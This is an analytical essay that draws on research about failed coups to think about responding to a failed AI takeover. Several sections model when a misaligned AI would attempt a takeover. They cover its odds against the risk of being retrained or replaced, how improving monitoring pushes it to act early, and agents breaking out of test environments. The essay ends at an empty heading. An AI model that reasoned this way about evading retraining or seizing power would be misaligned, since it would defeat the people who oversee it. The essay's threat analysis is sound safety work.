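# Responding to a failed AI takeover: what the aftermath of failed coups suggests

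## What coups, coup-proofing and a failed AI takeover are

A coup d'état is an attempt by soldiers or officials to remove their own government by illegal means. About half of all coup attempts fail. The surviving government must then decide quickly, and with poor information, whom to dismiss, what powers to claim, which forces to trust with weapons and whom to put on trial. Political scientists have studied how these decisions affect leaders, armies and constitutions. A society that had stopped an artificial intelligence (AI) system from seizing power would face similar decisions without a precedent of its own, and the history of failed coups may offer a substitute. Little has been written about this comparison. Where no author is named for an inference from coups to AI, it is an extrapolation from the evidence on coups, and its value depends on how similar the two situations are.

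### Attempts, failures, plots and self-coups

In *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, the political scientists Powell and Thyne define a coup attempt as an illegal and overt effort by the military or other elites within the state to unseat the sitting executive. The target has to be the chief executive. The Argentine military forced President Frondizi's cabinet to resign in 1959, but Frondizi himself stayed in office, so the episode does not count. The perpetrators have to come from inside the state, though they can have foreign help. The overthrow of Mosaddeq in Iran in 1953 therefore counts despite the CIA's part in it, but the fall of Idi Amin to the Tanzanian army in 1979 does not. A definition limited to soldiers would have missed the 1962 attempt led by Mamadou Dia, the prime minister of Senegal, which failed because he could not win support throughout the military. An attempt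 does not have to be violent, and most are bloodless.

"Overt" means that someone makes a visible move to take power. This excludes plots, in which conspirators plan a coup but have not yet acted. In October 2000, for example, the Haitian government arrested eight senior police officers over an alleged plot, but nobody had tried to take power, so nobody can say whether the officers would have. Powell and Thyne exclude such cases partly because the press often misses them and partly because governments have reason to invent them. The Cline Center, a research institute at the University of Illinois, instead records conspiracies in their own category, and the Center for Systemic Peace lists plots and alleged plots separately from attempts.

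Powell and Thyne count a coup attempt as failed if the plotters do not hold power for at least seven days. The Soviet coup of August 1991 failed by this definition, because the plotters deposed Gorbachev for only three days. Powell and Thyne concede that a week is somewhat arbitrary, but they prefer it to asking whether the plotters installed a government they chose, because that test requires knowing the plotters' motives, and coup leaders almost always claim democratic ones.

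A self-coup is an illegal attempt by a sitting leader to stay in power or to seize the powers of other institutions. Powell and Thyne removed 52 self-coups from their list because nobody in them is trying to unseat the executive. Zhu (2024) covers them in *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, calling them "autocoups".

### How often coups fail, and how firm the count is

Powell and Thyne started with 2,141 reported events from fourteen earlier datasets and rejected more than 800 after checking them. In 171 cases they could find no evidence that the event had happened, and in 167 nobody had overtly challenged the executive. Their final list has 457 attempts between 1950 and 2010, of which 230, or 50.3 per cent, failed. Colpus, the dataset that Chin, Carter and Wright (2021) introduced in *The Varieties of Coups D'état*, shows a similar failure rate from 1946 onwards. Nearly three-quarters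 of attempts took place in dictatorships, so most evidence about the aftermath of failed coups comes from governments with few checks on the leader.

Coup lists with similar totals can still disagree about individual cases. On 20 September 1979, French paratroopers allied with David Dacko ousted Bokassa, the ruler of the Central African Republic. Powell and Thyne's list counts this as a successful coup. The coup appendix to *Terrorism and the Fate of Dictators*, which rechecks that list event by event, removes it as a foreign invasion whose local leader had already broken with the regime. Powell and Thyne's rule about foreign armies, which keeps Amin's fall off their list, seems to exclude it too.

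Colpus uses yet another boundary for what counts as a coup. *African coups in the COVID-19 era* (2023) reports that Colpus counts the Chadian army's installation of President Déby's son in April 2021 as a successful coup, although Déby had died in battle the day before and the army had only kept his constitutional successor from taking office. In a sample of dictatorships in 114 countries between 1946 and 2010, the Powell–Thyne and Colpus measures of failed coups correlate at 0.70, where 1 would be an exact match.

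Failed coups are harder to count than successful ones, because a coup that collapses within the hour may leave little trace outside the government's own account. *Coup agency and prospects for democracy* (Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz, 2021) compares its dataset with five others. The counts of successful coups range from 207 to 238, and the counts of failures, by subtraction, from 202 to 320. The datasets with the lowest and highest counts of failures cover the same years. Datasets with nearly the same total can also list different coups. Albrecht and colleagues dropped 34 of Powell and Thyne's events, added 37 others, and required ten days in power for success instead of seven. A finding about failed coups that rests on one dataset should therefore be checked against a second.

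### Why coups collapse, and what coup-proofing does

Most soldiers take no part in planning a coup, but its outcome depends on what they do once it begins. Naunihal Singh argues in *Seizing Power* (2014) that they face a coordination problem. Whatever an officer thinks of the government, he mainly wants to avoid ending up on the losing side or shooting at other soldiers. So he does what he expects other officers to do, and they do the same. The outcome can therefore differ from what most officers wanted. Plotters head for the broadcasting station because they can win by making their victory look certain before it is. The government can survive by showing in time that it is still in control.

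This account fits the coding rules in *Terrorism and the Fate of Dictators*, which count a public announcement by the plotters that the leader has fallen as a coup event even if no troops move. It also fits Albrecht and colleagues' finding that attempts from the top of the military hierarchy succeed much more often than attempts from the middle and lower ranks. On Singh's reasoning, this is because everyone already expects a general's orders to be obeyed, so he doesn't have to bluff as a captain would.

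Coup-proofing covers the measures that an incumbent (the leader or government that a coup attempt tries to remove) takes to make a coup less likely, or less likely to succeed. The usual instruments are:

- setting up armed forces outside the regular military's command, known as counterbalancing;
- purging officers whom the leader suspects of disloyalty;
- filling sensitive posts from the leader's own family, tribe, ethnic group or party;
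- rotating officers between posts before they can build a following;
- dividing the command, so that units report separately to the leader;
- placing informers or political officers in the ranks;
- giving officers pay, housing or business interests that they would lose with the regime;
- keeping ammunition, fuel or joint training from units that could reach the capital;
- bringing in foreign troops or advisers as a guarantee.

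François Duvalier's Haiti used several of these measures at once. The strongest security forces stood outside the army's chain of command, and Duvalier had driven earlier commanders into exile and left the army unable to organize on its own. In April 1970 Colonel Octave Cayard shelled the National Palace from three coast-guard cutters, apparently the only three in working order. No wider rebellion followed. In Singh's terms, Duvalier had left Cayard almost no one whose expectations he could change. Cayard sailed with his crews to the American base at Guantánamo.

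### What would count as a failed AI takeover

A misaligned AI system is one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. In a failed AI takeover, such a system tries to seize decisive power over people or institutions, but people detect the attempt and stop it.

A malfunction, such as faulty software that blacks out a city, is not a takeover, however much damage it does, because it involves no attempt to gain power. Human misuse differs from a takeover because a person supplies the aim. If a general used AI systems to overthrow a president, that would be a coup with new weapons, and the general would be the one to arrest. Takeovers are hardest to distinguish from unauthorized actions with limited aims. The equivalent in research on coups is the mutiny. Powell and Thyne mention Nepalese police who revolted against their officers over bad food rations but never challenged the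 prime minister. An AI system that breaks out of a test environment to find the answers to the test is closer to a mutiny than to a coup. On present evidence, the break-ins by AI agents that developers disclosed in 2026 seem to belong in the same category.

The scale of the harm alone does not determine whether an AI has attempted a takeover. A system that used violence to seize whatever it needed to tamper with its own reward signal, and then sat idle, would not count because its aim was limited. A bid for power would count even if it were very badly executed. If developers catch a system planning a takeover before it has acted, it has plotted a takeover but not attempted one. The seven-day rule has no counterpart here, since an attempt fails if people stop the system, however long it held power. An AI that ran a small country for a month before its defeat would therefore have failed.

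### Whether such failures will occur

Some people who write about AI risk doubt that there will ever be an aftermath to manage. They argue that a system too weak to do serious damage will alarm nobody, and that a system strong enough to overcome human resistance will not fail. A system in the narrow range between the two would probably know that it could not yet be sure of winning, so it would behave well and wait until it could win. People would then see either nothing much or a successful takeover.

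Many people can kill or terrify large numbers of others but cannot seize a state, and it is not clear why AI systems would skip that range of capability. The range looks narrow only if an attempt has to come close to success before it frightens anyone.

Waiting also carries risk. Let *p* be a system's chance of success if it moves now, *q* its chance if it moves in a year, and *d* the chance that its developers discover, retrain or replace it in the meantime. If it cares only about eventual success, and has no chance left once any of those things happens, waiting is better only when (1 − *d*)*q* > *p*. A system that puts *d* at one half must expect its chances to more than double over the year to justify waiting. Strong defences can therefore prompt an early attempt. If monitoring is improving, *d* rises and *q* may fall below *p*, which gives the system reason to act now even if it would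 have preferred to wait. An officer who expects to lose his post in the next purge faces the same choice. But defences also lower *p*, and a system that finds its current situation tolerable may decide never to try.

A system might also attempt a takeover too early by mistake. Suppose that a thousand systems each estimate how many years of preparation a takeover needs. The true answer is ten, and their estimates are right on average, with independent, normally distributed errors and a standard deviation of two years. The system with the lowest estimate moves first, and that estimate will typically be about three and a half years. With only three systems, it would be a little over eight, so the first attempt would come much closer to readiness. This result depends heavily on the errors being independent. Models in one model family (models that share a base model, training data or training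 method) would tend to make the same mistake, so a thousand of them may provide only a handful of independent estimates. A system might also fail through plain incompetence, for example by not realizing that it is running on the machines it is about to destroy.

The sceptical argument fails if even one capable system is impatient or poorly calibrated, so the reply seems stronger. But the reply gives limited comfort, because developers who correct each clumsy failure may be left with only the patient systems. The two sides also disagree about what an early failure has to achieve. If it must change the minds of most people who had dismissed the danger, few events would qualify. A failed takeover in the sense used here can leave public opinion unchanged, and somebody will still have to decide how to respond immediately afterwards.

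### The argument by analogy

The case for consulting the history of coups at that point runs as follows.

1. A government that has survived a coup attempt and a society that has stopped an AI takeover face the same kind of problem. An attempt from inside has failed, and those in charge must decide whom or what to remove, which powers to take, which forces or systems to rely on and whom to hold responsible, without knowing who or what else was involved.
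2. After failed coups, these decisions have had effects on security and on the distribution of power that researchers can identify.
3. The causes that produced those effects would also operate after a failed AI takeover.

The aftermath of failed coups is evidence about which responses to a failed AI takeover would make people safer and which would create new dangers.

The argument depends most on the third premise, which may hold for some responses but not others. Human governments apply emergency powers, inquiries and prosecutions to human institutions, and people in office face much the same temptations whatever the government has just survived. Purges and rival security forces, when they work, do so largely because of what the suspects expect and fear, so the premise holds for them only if AI systems react to threats and to one another somewhat as officers do.

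## Whether leaders and regimes that survive a coup become safer

### Four meanings of "safer"

A government that has survived a coup attempt can become safer in at least four ways. The leader may stay in office longer. The regime, meaning the ruling group and the arrangements by which it rules, may last longer, under that leader or another. Fewer people may attempt another coup. And the population may be governed better, or at least less violently. One of these outcomes can improve without the others. For example, a president who puts his cousins in charge of the army may stay in office until he dies of old age, even though he has to put down a plot every few years and most of his subjects would leave the country if they could.

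Much of the research measures how long the leader stays in office or how much power he has over his colleagues. After a failed AI takeover, people would care more about whether another system attempts one and how their own institutions treat them in the meantime. Findings about tenure are only indirect evidence on those questions.

### Purges and the leader's time in office

Some leaders last for decades after surviving a coup, and others fall soon afterwards. To explain the difference, Easton and Siverson (2018), in *Leader survival and purges after a failed coup d'état*, compared how severely leaders punished the attempt with how long they then stayed in office. Authoritarian leaders who purged more harshly stayed in power longer. Easton and Siverson's explanation is that a purge removes known and potential rivals and deters others. Democratic leaders gained no advantage from purging, probably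 because they mostly lose office through elections and term limits, which a purge of officers does not affect. Changes in military spending did not lengthen tenure.

A purge can also provoke the coup it is meant to prevent. *When to Expect a Coup D'État?* (Gassebner, Gutmann and Voigt 2016) gives the expected value of a coup to its plotters as *pB* + (1 − *p*)*C*, where *p* is the chance of success, *B* is what they gain if they win, and *C*, a negative number, is what they get if they fail. Officers act when this value exceeds the value to them of leaving things as they are. Removing plotters lowers *p*, because fewer people remain who could organize an attempt, and harsh punishment lowers *C*. But an officer who expects to lose his post or his liberty in the next purge also gets less from leaving things as they are. If that value falls by more than the expected value of a coup does, the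 purge has made him more likely to act.

Leaders who survive a coup may also have been stronger than those who fell, and this can make a purge look useful when it is not. Suppose that half of all leaders who face a coup are strong and half are weak. Strong leaders defeat four attempts in five and weak leaders one in five. Unless a coup removes them, strong leaders last another ten years and weak ones another two, whether or not they face an attempt. Four-fifths of the survivors are then strong, so survivors last 8.4 years on average, compared with six for the whole group if there had been no coups, even though surviving did not lengthen any leader's rule. If all the strong survivors purge harshly and none of the weak ones dare to, the leaders who purge will outlast the other survivors by eight years, even though the purges have no effect.

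Easton and Siverson's result is consistent with purges protecting authoritarian leaders, but also with purges having no effect and strong leaders carrying out more of them. Comparing survivors with leaders who never faced a coup biases the comparison in the other direction, because plotters prefer to strike at leaders who look weak.

### How failed coups concentrate power

One way to reduce this problem is to follow the same leader before and after the attempt, as the main study of personalization after failed coups does. Personalization is the shift of control over appointments, security forces and party from a ruling group to one leader. The study scores it in dictatorships between 0 and 1. Timoneda, Escribà-Folch and Chin list the components of the score in the *Online Appendix for The Rush to Personalize*. Half concern the security forces: whether the dictator personally controls the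 security apparatus, has created his own paramilitary force, promotes officers for loyalty, and purges officers without trial. The other half concern high office and the ruling party, such as whether he alone chooses the party's executive committee.

The sample contains 139 failed coups between 1946 and 2010. A dictator's score rose by an average of 0.009 in a year without a coup attempt and 0.06 in a year in which he survived one. In a statistical model of the three years on either side of the attempt, the score drifts slightly downwards beforehand, then climbs from 0.366 at the time of the coup to 0.497 within 24 months, an increase of about 36 per cent. Most of the change is in control of the security forces. The rise in control over the party is smaller and could be due to chance. Purges alone do not explain the result, because the score for the security forces still rises when Timoneda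 and colleagues leave purges out of it.

Because the model compares each leader with himself, fixed traits such as his family's standing in the army cannot explain the rise. Power that was already growing before the attempt could still explain it, although the slight decline beforehand counts against this. The study therefore adds a second test, called a synthetic control. It compares 23 periods of rule in which the leader survived a coup and no coup succeeded in the three years before or after to a weighted average of 39 other periods that saw a successful coup but no failed one. The study chooses the weights so that the two groups follow similar paths before the attempt. Twelve months after the attempt, the survivors' score is 0.06 higher.

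Comparing leaders who survived coups with leaders who fell assumes that luck decides many coups, so that both groups faced similar danger. Luck matters, but Albrecht and colleagues found that attempts from the top of the hierarchy succeed much more often, which suggests that the two groups faced different kinds of opponent. The synthetic control makes a causal effect more likely, but it does not rule out that stronger leaders both defeat coups and gather power afterwards.

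The effect is also weaker in the long run. When the study uses all available years instead of the three years on either side of the coup, the estimates remain positive, but most only approach statistical significance. Dictators who never face a coup also tend to accumulate power over time, so a failed coup may speed up a concentration of power that many dictators would have achieved anyway.

The proposed explanation is that a dictator's colleagues have one serious sanction against him, removing him by force, and that this threat loses credibility for a time after some of them try it and fail. The dictator also learns who is loyal. Colleagues who stayed out of the attempt have seen that a rival faction might have displaced them, so they may accept a stronger leader as the lesser danger. In *Domestic Political Institutions, Leadership Survival and Conflicts in Dictatorships*, Koga similarly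 argues that any coup, successful or not, temporarily makes it harder for elites to coordinate against a dictator. Data on military purges under 438 dictators between 1969 and 2003 support this argument.

Libya is a strong example of this process. Muammar Gaddafi took power in a coup in 1969 and at first ruled through a Revolutionary Command Council of twelve officers. He gave up the premiership to a colleague in 1972 and his remaining administrative duties in 1974, though he still commanded the armed forces. In 1975 a faction of the council and several army officers organized a coup, which failed. Gaddafi cut the council to five members and abolished it two years later. He stopped recruiting soldiers on professional grounds and placed members of his tribe, and later his family, in sensitive security posts. His personalization score rose by 62 per cent.

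Gaddafi kept power for another 36 years, so his response worked in that sense, but it did not stop further attempts. In August 1980 he needed help from East German military advisers to crush a revolt by an air force unit at Tobruk, and in October 1993 members of the Warfalla, a tribe that had been his ally, took part in another failed coup. He answered these attempts by building up other forces to counterbalance the army. It is hard to call the population safer in 1976 than in 1974, since Libyans lived with torture and extrajudicial executions. The regime ended in 2011 in a civil war in which Gaddafi died.

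A surge in a leader's personal power may be less likely after a failed AI takeover than after a failed coup. The personalization study repeated its analysis for failed assassination attempts and outbreaks of civil war, and found that neither led to a strong rise in personalization in the short term. This suggests that violence and fear are not enough, and that a leader gains power after a failed coup because people inside the ruling group tried to remove him and lost, which makes their threats less credible. An AI system that attempted a takeover would usually not be among the people who keep a president or chief executive in check, so its defeat would not weaken their threats.

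This inference rests on two null results, and it is weaker if any humans helped the AI. A president who could accuse ministers or generals of siding with the AI would be in much the same position as Gaddafi in 1975. He would have grounds to remove them, and their colleagues would have reason to prove their loyalty. A false accusation might work nearly as well if people believed it.

### Whether failed coups open the way to democracy

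Leaders who survive a coup might instead reform. Thyne and Powell (2016), in *Coup d'état or Coup d'Autocracy?*, argued that a failed coup is a credible signal to a leader that he must reform if he wants to stay in power, because officers who risk execution to remove him show their discontent more convincingly than words could. Using data on authoritarian regimes from 1950 to 2008, they found that a failed coup in the previous three years roughly doubled the likelihood of democratization in a given year. Successful coups had nearly the same effect. Democratization was still unlikely, and Thyne and Powell accepted that bad outcomes were far more common.

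Powell later revisited the finding with different co-authors and came to doubt it. In *Failed coups, democratization, and authoritarian entrenchment*, Powell, Smith and Chacha (2019) looked at the thirteen transitions to democracy that followed failed coups in the original data. These data record a transition when a country reaches +6 on the Polity scale, which runs from −10 (full autocracy) to +10 (full democracy).

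| What else had happened recently | Transitions |
|---|---|
| A successful coup | Argentina 1973, Portugal 1976, Ghana 1979, Bolivia 1982, Haiti 1990, Mali 1992 |
| The leader's removal by other means | Venezuela 1958, Dominican Republic 1962, Philippines 1987, Panama 1989, Peru 2001 |
| Neither | Zambia 1991, Madagascar 1992 |

In eleven of the thirteen cases, then, somebody had recently removed a ruler, which is a more obvious cause of change than a failed coup. An assassination had ended Rafael Trujillo's rule in the Dominican Republic, and mass protests had driven out Marcos Pérez Jiménez in Venezuela. The statistical model can also get the order of events badly wrong, as it does for Mali. Soldiers under Amadou Toumani Touré overthrew the dictator there in March 1991 and began preparing elections. In July the interior minister attempted a coup. Touré said the plotters acted because they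 opposed handing power to civilians. The elections went ahead in 1992, and the model attributes the transition partly to the failed coup.

Zambia and Madagascar are the two remaining cases. In Madagascar, the government had already scheduled elections when an armed group seized a radio station in July 1992. Early reports called them soldiers, but later reports identified them as followers of a radical preacher, so the episode may not have been a coup attempt. Zambia is the best case for the original theory. Soldiers announced on the radio in June 1990 that they had overthrown President Kenneth Kaunda, and crowds celebrated. Kaunda survived and afterwards allowed a multiparty election, which he lost. But protests and riots over food prices had come before the coup attempt, and Kaunda had already promised a referendum on one-party rule. The attempt may have pushed him from a referendum to a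 direct election, and Powell and colleagues concede that the case gives some evidence of a change in policy.

One partial success in thirteen transitions is poor support for a doubling, but the re-examination does not show that the true effect is zero. A different measure of democracy would have raised the number of transitions to 23, and Powell and colleagues kept to the original thirteen to test the original result. Their stronger point is that the data record when a transition was complete, often years after it began, so a failed coup can appear to cause a process already under way.

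Instead of the signal theory, they propose that failed coups strengthen whatever course a government is already following. Many coup attempts aim to block a policy. When one fails, its supporters have exposed themselves, and the government has a legal reason to remove them. This helps democrats too. In September 2015 the presidential guard of Burkina Faso seized the leaders of a transitional government a month before elections, then surrendered after a week of protest and pressure from abroad. Parliament dissolved the guard, and the elections took place in November.

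In Kenya, by contrast, President Daniel arap Moi tightened his control after a failed coup. His government had already suppressed dissent, banned ethnic welfare societies and, in June 1982, amended the constitution to make Kenya a one-party state. On 1 August, junior members of the air force took over the airport, the central bank and the national broadcaster and declared that they had overthrown him, citing the erosion of civil liberties among their reasons. The attempt collapsed by the end of the day. Moi then detained leading opposition politicians, dismissed the heads of the air force, the police and the paramilitary police, and took away parliament's right to obtain information from his office. He also turned on Charles Njonjo, a former ally whose influence over the security services had made him a rival.

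Moi then called an early election for September 1983, and many of Njonjo's supporters lost their seats. He used the election to replace independent politicians with people who owed their careers to him, so it was not a step towards democracy. By 1988 Moi controlled the ruling party, which decided who could stand for parliament.

The idea that a failed coup pushes a leader further along his existing course fits Kenya better than Libya, where Gaddafi had been giving up offices before 1975. It also fits poorly with the slight average decline in personalization before failed coups. Siaka Stevens of Sierra Leone is closer to the Kenyan case. He had banned an opposition party and begun removing officers of a rival ethnic group before the coup attempt of March 1971, and within a month of it he had a new constitution and an executive presidency. A leader's earlier conduct seems to be a useful but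 imperfect guide to how he will use the opportunity a failed coup gives him. After an AI takeover attempt, a government that had already been weakening courts and legislatures would deserve particular suspicion if it asked for new powers, while a good record would be only partly reassuring.

### Protest and the direction of change

The public's actions at the time also appear to affect the outcome. In *Clouds with silver linings*, Dahl and Gleditsch (2023) combined data on coups from 1950 to 2019 with data on large nonviolent campaigns for regime change. They measured any movement on the Polity scale, including changes too small to count as a transition, and used exact dates to avoid crediting a coup with earlier reforms. In their model, the influence of a coup or a campaign halves every two years.

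Among non-democracies, a failed coup without a protest campaign had almost no effect on the Polity score. A campaign without a coup was associated with a rise of about 1.1 points in the first year. When a failed coup and a campaign coincided, the estimates add up to a rise of about 2.3 points in the first year and around six over four years. A six-point rise would take a country from the middle of the scale to the threshold that Powell and colleagues used for democracy. A successful coup without protest was associated with a fall of around two points over the same four years.

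A campaign can make a leader more willing to concede after a failed coup because his officers have just shown that they are divided. He cannot be sure that troops will fire on a crowd, and he may need allies outside the ruling group, so concessions look less dangerous than repression. The evidence for this combined effect is thinner for failed coups than the size of the estimate suggests. Only 93 cases involve a coup close to a campaign, and that count includes successful coups. When Dahl and Gleditsch replaced the gradual decay with fixed periods, the extra effect of a failed coup held only for a one-year period. Protest also usually came before the coup, so, as in Zambia, the protesters might have won much of what they wanted without it.

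The absence of an effect without protest can be consistent with the rise in personalization, because the two studies measure different things. Polity covers how a country chooses its executive, what limits the executive faces and how citizens can take part in politics. A dictator who replaces his fellow officers with relatives may change little of that, because the country was already a dictatorship. Some countries can also change severely even when the average effect is near zero. After a failed coup in Equatorial Guinea in 1969, President Nguema suspended the constitution and began to rule by decree, and the country's Polity score fell from 2 to −7.

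If the same pattern held after a failed AI takeover, the attempt alone would not lead governments or developers to share power or accept more oversight. They would be more likely to do so if an organized public were already demanding it. But a frightened public might demand the opposite, and the campaigns in these data opposed rulers rather than asking them for protection.

### Whether one attempt leads to another

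Countries that have had one coup tend to have more. In *Poverty, the Coup Trap, and the Seizure of Executive Power*, the political scientists John Londregan and Keith Poole examined 121 countries between 1950 and 1982 and found that poverty made coups much more likely. After allowing for the possibility that coups and low income cause each other, they still found that a coup made further coups more likely, an effect known as the "coup trap". They excluded failed coups on the ground, as Powell and colleagues report, that there is no such thing as half a coup, so their result does not directly show what happens after a coup fails.

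Later work counts failed attempts as well. Researchers had proposed so many causes of coups that almost any of them could look important in a suitably chosen model. Gassebner and colleagues tested 66 of them on monthly data from 164 countries between 1952 and 2011. Each model contained a few widely accepted causes, the factor being tested and up to three others. They ran more than three million such models to see which factors kept their effect regardless of the others included. Most did not, but previous coups, slow economic growth and other forms of political violence did.

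This finding is compatible with Easton and Siverson's. A harsh leader may outlast a mild one even though both face more attempts than a leader in a country without a history of coups. Gaddafi survived at least two more attempts after 1975. Long tenure after a failed coup is therefore poor evidence that the danger of another attempt has passed.

The repetition of coups has two main explanations, which are hard to separate. One is that the original causes remain. Brosio (2025), in *The Coup Trap*, stresses that states stay at high risk unless conditions such as economic development and competitive elections change. The other is that each coup makes the next one easier. Gassebner and colleagues suggest that a recent coup shows potential plotters that organizing one is possible. Some of their models control for all fixed differences between countries, which removes the effect of permanent causes,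 such as geography, but not of causes that build up and fade over a decade, such as a decline in army discipline.

The two explanations suggest different precautions for AI systems. If the original causes matter most, stopping one system achieves little until its developers learn what led it to act, because other models in the same family or in a similar role may do the same. If the example matters most, developers would also have to consider what later systems learn from accounts of the attempt, including how it failed. Developers could test the effect of the example in a way that governments cannot with their officers, by placing related systems in a simulation of the original situation, with and without knowledge of the earlier attempt, and comparing what they do. The results would be hard to trust if the systems recognized the simulation as a test.

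## Checking whether the attempt was real and who gains from saying so

Leaders tend to gain power after surviving a coup attempt, so their opponents often suspect them of arranging it. They are sometimes right. *When Are Coups Fake News?* (Chin 2020) gives the example of Ferdinand Marcos, who fabricated an assassination attempt on his defence minister in September 1972 and used it to declare martial law in the Philippines. A government that acts on a false account removes the wrong people and takes powers that no danger justifies. But if the public wrongly dismisses a real attempt, the people behind it may stay in place.

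### Four explanations for an alleged attempt

An attempt is genuine if the plotters acted on their own initiative and the incumbent either did not know or tried to stop them. It is permitted if the incumbent knew and let it go ahead. It is staged if the incumbent or his agents arranged for the troops to move. It is invented if nobody acted or planned to, in which case the accusers rely on forged documents, forced confessions or unsupported claims.

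| Explanation | Evidence that would support it | What else could produce that evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine | Messages between plotters from before the event; a plan for governing afterwards; real danger to the leader | The plotters sincerely joined a coup that the leader's agents had set in motion |
| Permitted | Proof that warnings reached the leader, who protected himself but left the plotters alone | He had received many false warnings, or his officials were incompetent |
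| Staged | An order, payment or promise of leniency from the leader's circle to those who moved | Captured plotters claim that they were obeying orders |
| Invented | Signs of forgery; no trace of the plot outside the accusers' own files | Investigators added forged evidence to a real case |

The table leaves out whether the leader gained because leaders gain from genuine attempts too. Suppose that one alleged attempt in ten is staged, that every leader who stages one gains power, and that nine in ten leaders who face a genuine attempt also gain power. Learning that a leader gained then raises the chance of staging from 10 to 11 per cent. Suppose also that leaders who stage attempts refuse an outside examination nine times in ten, and leaders who face genuine ones refuse three times in ten. A refusal alone then raises the chance of staging from 10 to 25 per cent. These figures are only illustrative,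 but they show why a leader's handling of the evidence is more informative than his gain. Even a refusal is far from proof, because governments may also refuse in order to hide their own negligence.

Nobody has a reliable count of fabricated coups. Chin reports that the Colpus dataset excludes 27 events because of credible concerns about staging, and counts another 14 as coup attempts even though at least one group denies that they were real. Even if all 14 were fakes, they would equal only 4 to 7 per cent of the failures in the datasets that Albrecht and colleagues compared. Staging therefore looks uncommon when troops have moved, although a skilful fake might never raise doubts.

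Plots are harder to judge. Marshall and Marshall (2019), in *Coup d'État Events, 1946-2018*, note that authorities often use allegations of a plot to justify repressing opposition leaders. Their list for the Center for Systemic Peace contains slightly more "alleged" plots than other plots, according to Chin, but an alleged plot may have been real. Ben Hammou, Powell and Sellers (2023), in *Sourcing and Bias in the Study of Coups*, checked the records for Syria, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against regional sources and found that datasets miss plots and rumours more often than attempts. Any estimate of the share of plots that governments invent would therefore be based on an incomplete list.

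*Terrorism and the Fate of Dictators* codes an attempt as staged if the leader supplies the only evidence for it and his opponents accuse him of orchestrating it to remove rivals. This test can mislabel a real mutiny as staged, since a leader who crushes one inside a barracks may be the only source and his opponents may accuse him anyway. It would also count a staged attempt as real if the leader arranged for tanks to enter a public square, because the whole city could see them.

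### Forged evidence in Turkey

In January 2010 the Turkish newspaper *Taraf* published plans for a coup, code-named Sledgehammer, that army officers had supposedly drawn up in 2003 and that included bombing an Istanbul mosque. In September 2012 a court convicted 331 of 365 defendants. *The Plot Against the Generals* (Rodrik 2014) explains how the defence showed that the plans were forgeries. The files were dated 2002 and 2003, but their raw data referred to Calibri, a font Microsoft first released in 2006. One document listed a drug company under a name it took only after a takeover in 2008.

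Rodrik is an economist and the son-in-law of the lead defendant, General Çetin Doğan, so he had an obvious interest in the outcome. But anyone with the files could check for the font. The constitutional court ruled in 2014 that the trial had been unfair, and a retrial court acquitted all 236 remaining defendants. According to Daily Sabah's *Evidence Gülenist figure Baransu presented in coup plot case 'definitely fabricated'* (2015), the retrial court called the digital evidence "definitely fabricated".

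Control of the evidence had kept the case going. Defence lawyers received copies of the documents in July 2010, but forensic images of the digital media only after November 2011, according to the defendants' petition, *Operation Sledgehammer Defendants v Government of Turkey* (2012). The images showed how files had reached the disks. Investigators had found one hard drive under the floor of a naval base, which seemed to tie the plans to the military. But sailors had last used the drive in July 2009, and somebody had later copied the files onto it from a computer whose clock had been set back.

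The same trick appeared in the Ergenekon trials, which concerned an alleged ultranationalist terrorist organization. Somebody had used a computer with its clock set back to copy incriminating files onto a foundation's hard drive, then erased them so that the police could recover them. Eurasianet's *Government Now Claims Trials That Helped it Consolidate Power Were a Sham* reports that in 2009 the analyst Gareth Jenkins found no evidence in the indictment that the organization existed.

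The Sledgehammer forgers had also mixed their files with genuine material. Doğan had chaired a military seminar in March 2003 at which officers discussed how to respond to an imagined Islamist uprising. *Turkey's ugly tradition of forged documents*, in Hürriyet Daily News, reports that Rodrik and his wife conceded that recordings of the seminar were "abnormal for a democracy". But 313 of the 365 defendants had no connection with the seminar. Suspicion of the officers who attended made the charges against everyone else easier to believe.

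The trials removed officers and opened their posts to others. They also helped the prime minister, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, who had publicly supported the accusations, consolidate his power over the secular establishment. Yet Rodrik attributes the forgeries to followers of the exiled preacher Fethullah Gülen in the police and judiciary, and Jenkins (2017), in *Myths and Mysteries*, also blames them for fabricated prosecutions. Gülen's followers were Erdoğan's allies at the time. Anyone who looked only for the main political beneficiary would have named Erdoğan and might have overlooked the people who handled the disks.

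### The "controlled coup" of July 2016

Soldiers tried to overthrow President Erdoğan on 15 July 2016. Turkey's main opposition party, the CHP, called it a "controlled coup". The party's report defined this as a coup that the government foresaw, failed to prevent and benefited from, according to *Main opposition CHP says government knew but failed to stop coup* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2017). The CHP was therefore alleging that the government let the coup happen, though others use the phrase to mean that the government staged it.

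The CHP pointed out that a newspaper columnist had written in the spring of 2016 about preparations within the army for a possible coup. The head of the intelligence service, Hakan Fidan, and the chief of the general staff, Hulusi Akar, met for six hours on 14 July. The next afternoon an army pilot went to intelligence headquarters and said he had orders to help kidnap Fidan. Jenkins (2021) adds in *Five Years after July 15* that Akar and Fidan met again that evening, and that Akar banned domestic military flights but took no other precautions. What they discussed remains unknown.

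There is also evidence against the claim. According to MERIP's *Turkey in a Tailspin* (2016), Erdoğan and his ministers learned of the attempt only once it was under way and could not reach Akar or Fidan, and they conceded a massive intelligence failure. Jenkins describes the government's response as slow and badly coordinated. Messages between plotters in Istanbul show that they, at least, believed the coup was real. Fox News' *Putting Turkey coup attempt into historical context* reports that Erdoğan cited the deaths of two of his bodyguards.

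The messages make it unlikely that the plotters knew they were taking part in a fake coup, though they could still have been manipulated. Jenkins suggests that intelligence agents may have spread talk of a coup to expose disloyal officers and then lost control, but he stresses that an explanation can fit the known facts and still be false. The pilot's warning came only hours before the attempt, so negligence could also explain the weak response. Full staging is therefore improbable, and it is possible but unproven that the authorities deliberately let the attempt go ahead.

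Some of the government's replies addressed the CHP's motives instead of its evidence. A deputy prime minister said talk of a "controlled coup" was the biggest support anyone could give the plotters. According to Daily Sabah (2017), the parliamentary committee on the coup asked in a report why the CHP's leader had begun to behave in tune with Gülen's followers.

The official account had its own gaps. The government blamed Gülen before it knew who most of the participants were. Six months later, Jenkins found that the case against Gülen himself depended almost entirely on a remark that Akar attributed to an officer, who denied making it. The government treated Gülen's guilt as settled in the purge that followed the coup attempt. Parliament's inquiry never produced a legally valid final report.

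### Disputed attempts in Bolivia and Guinea-Bissau

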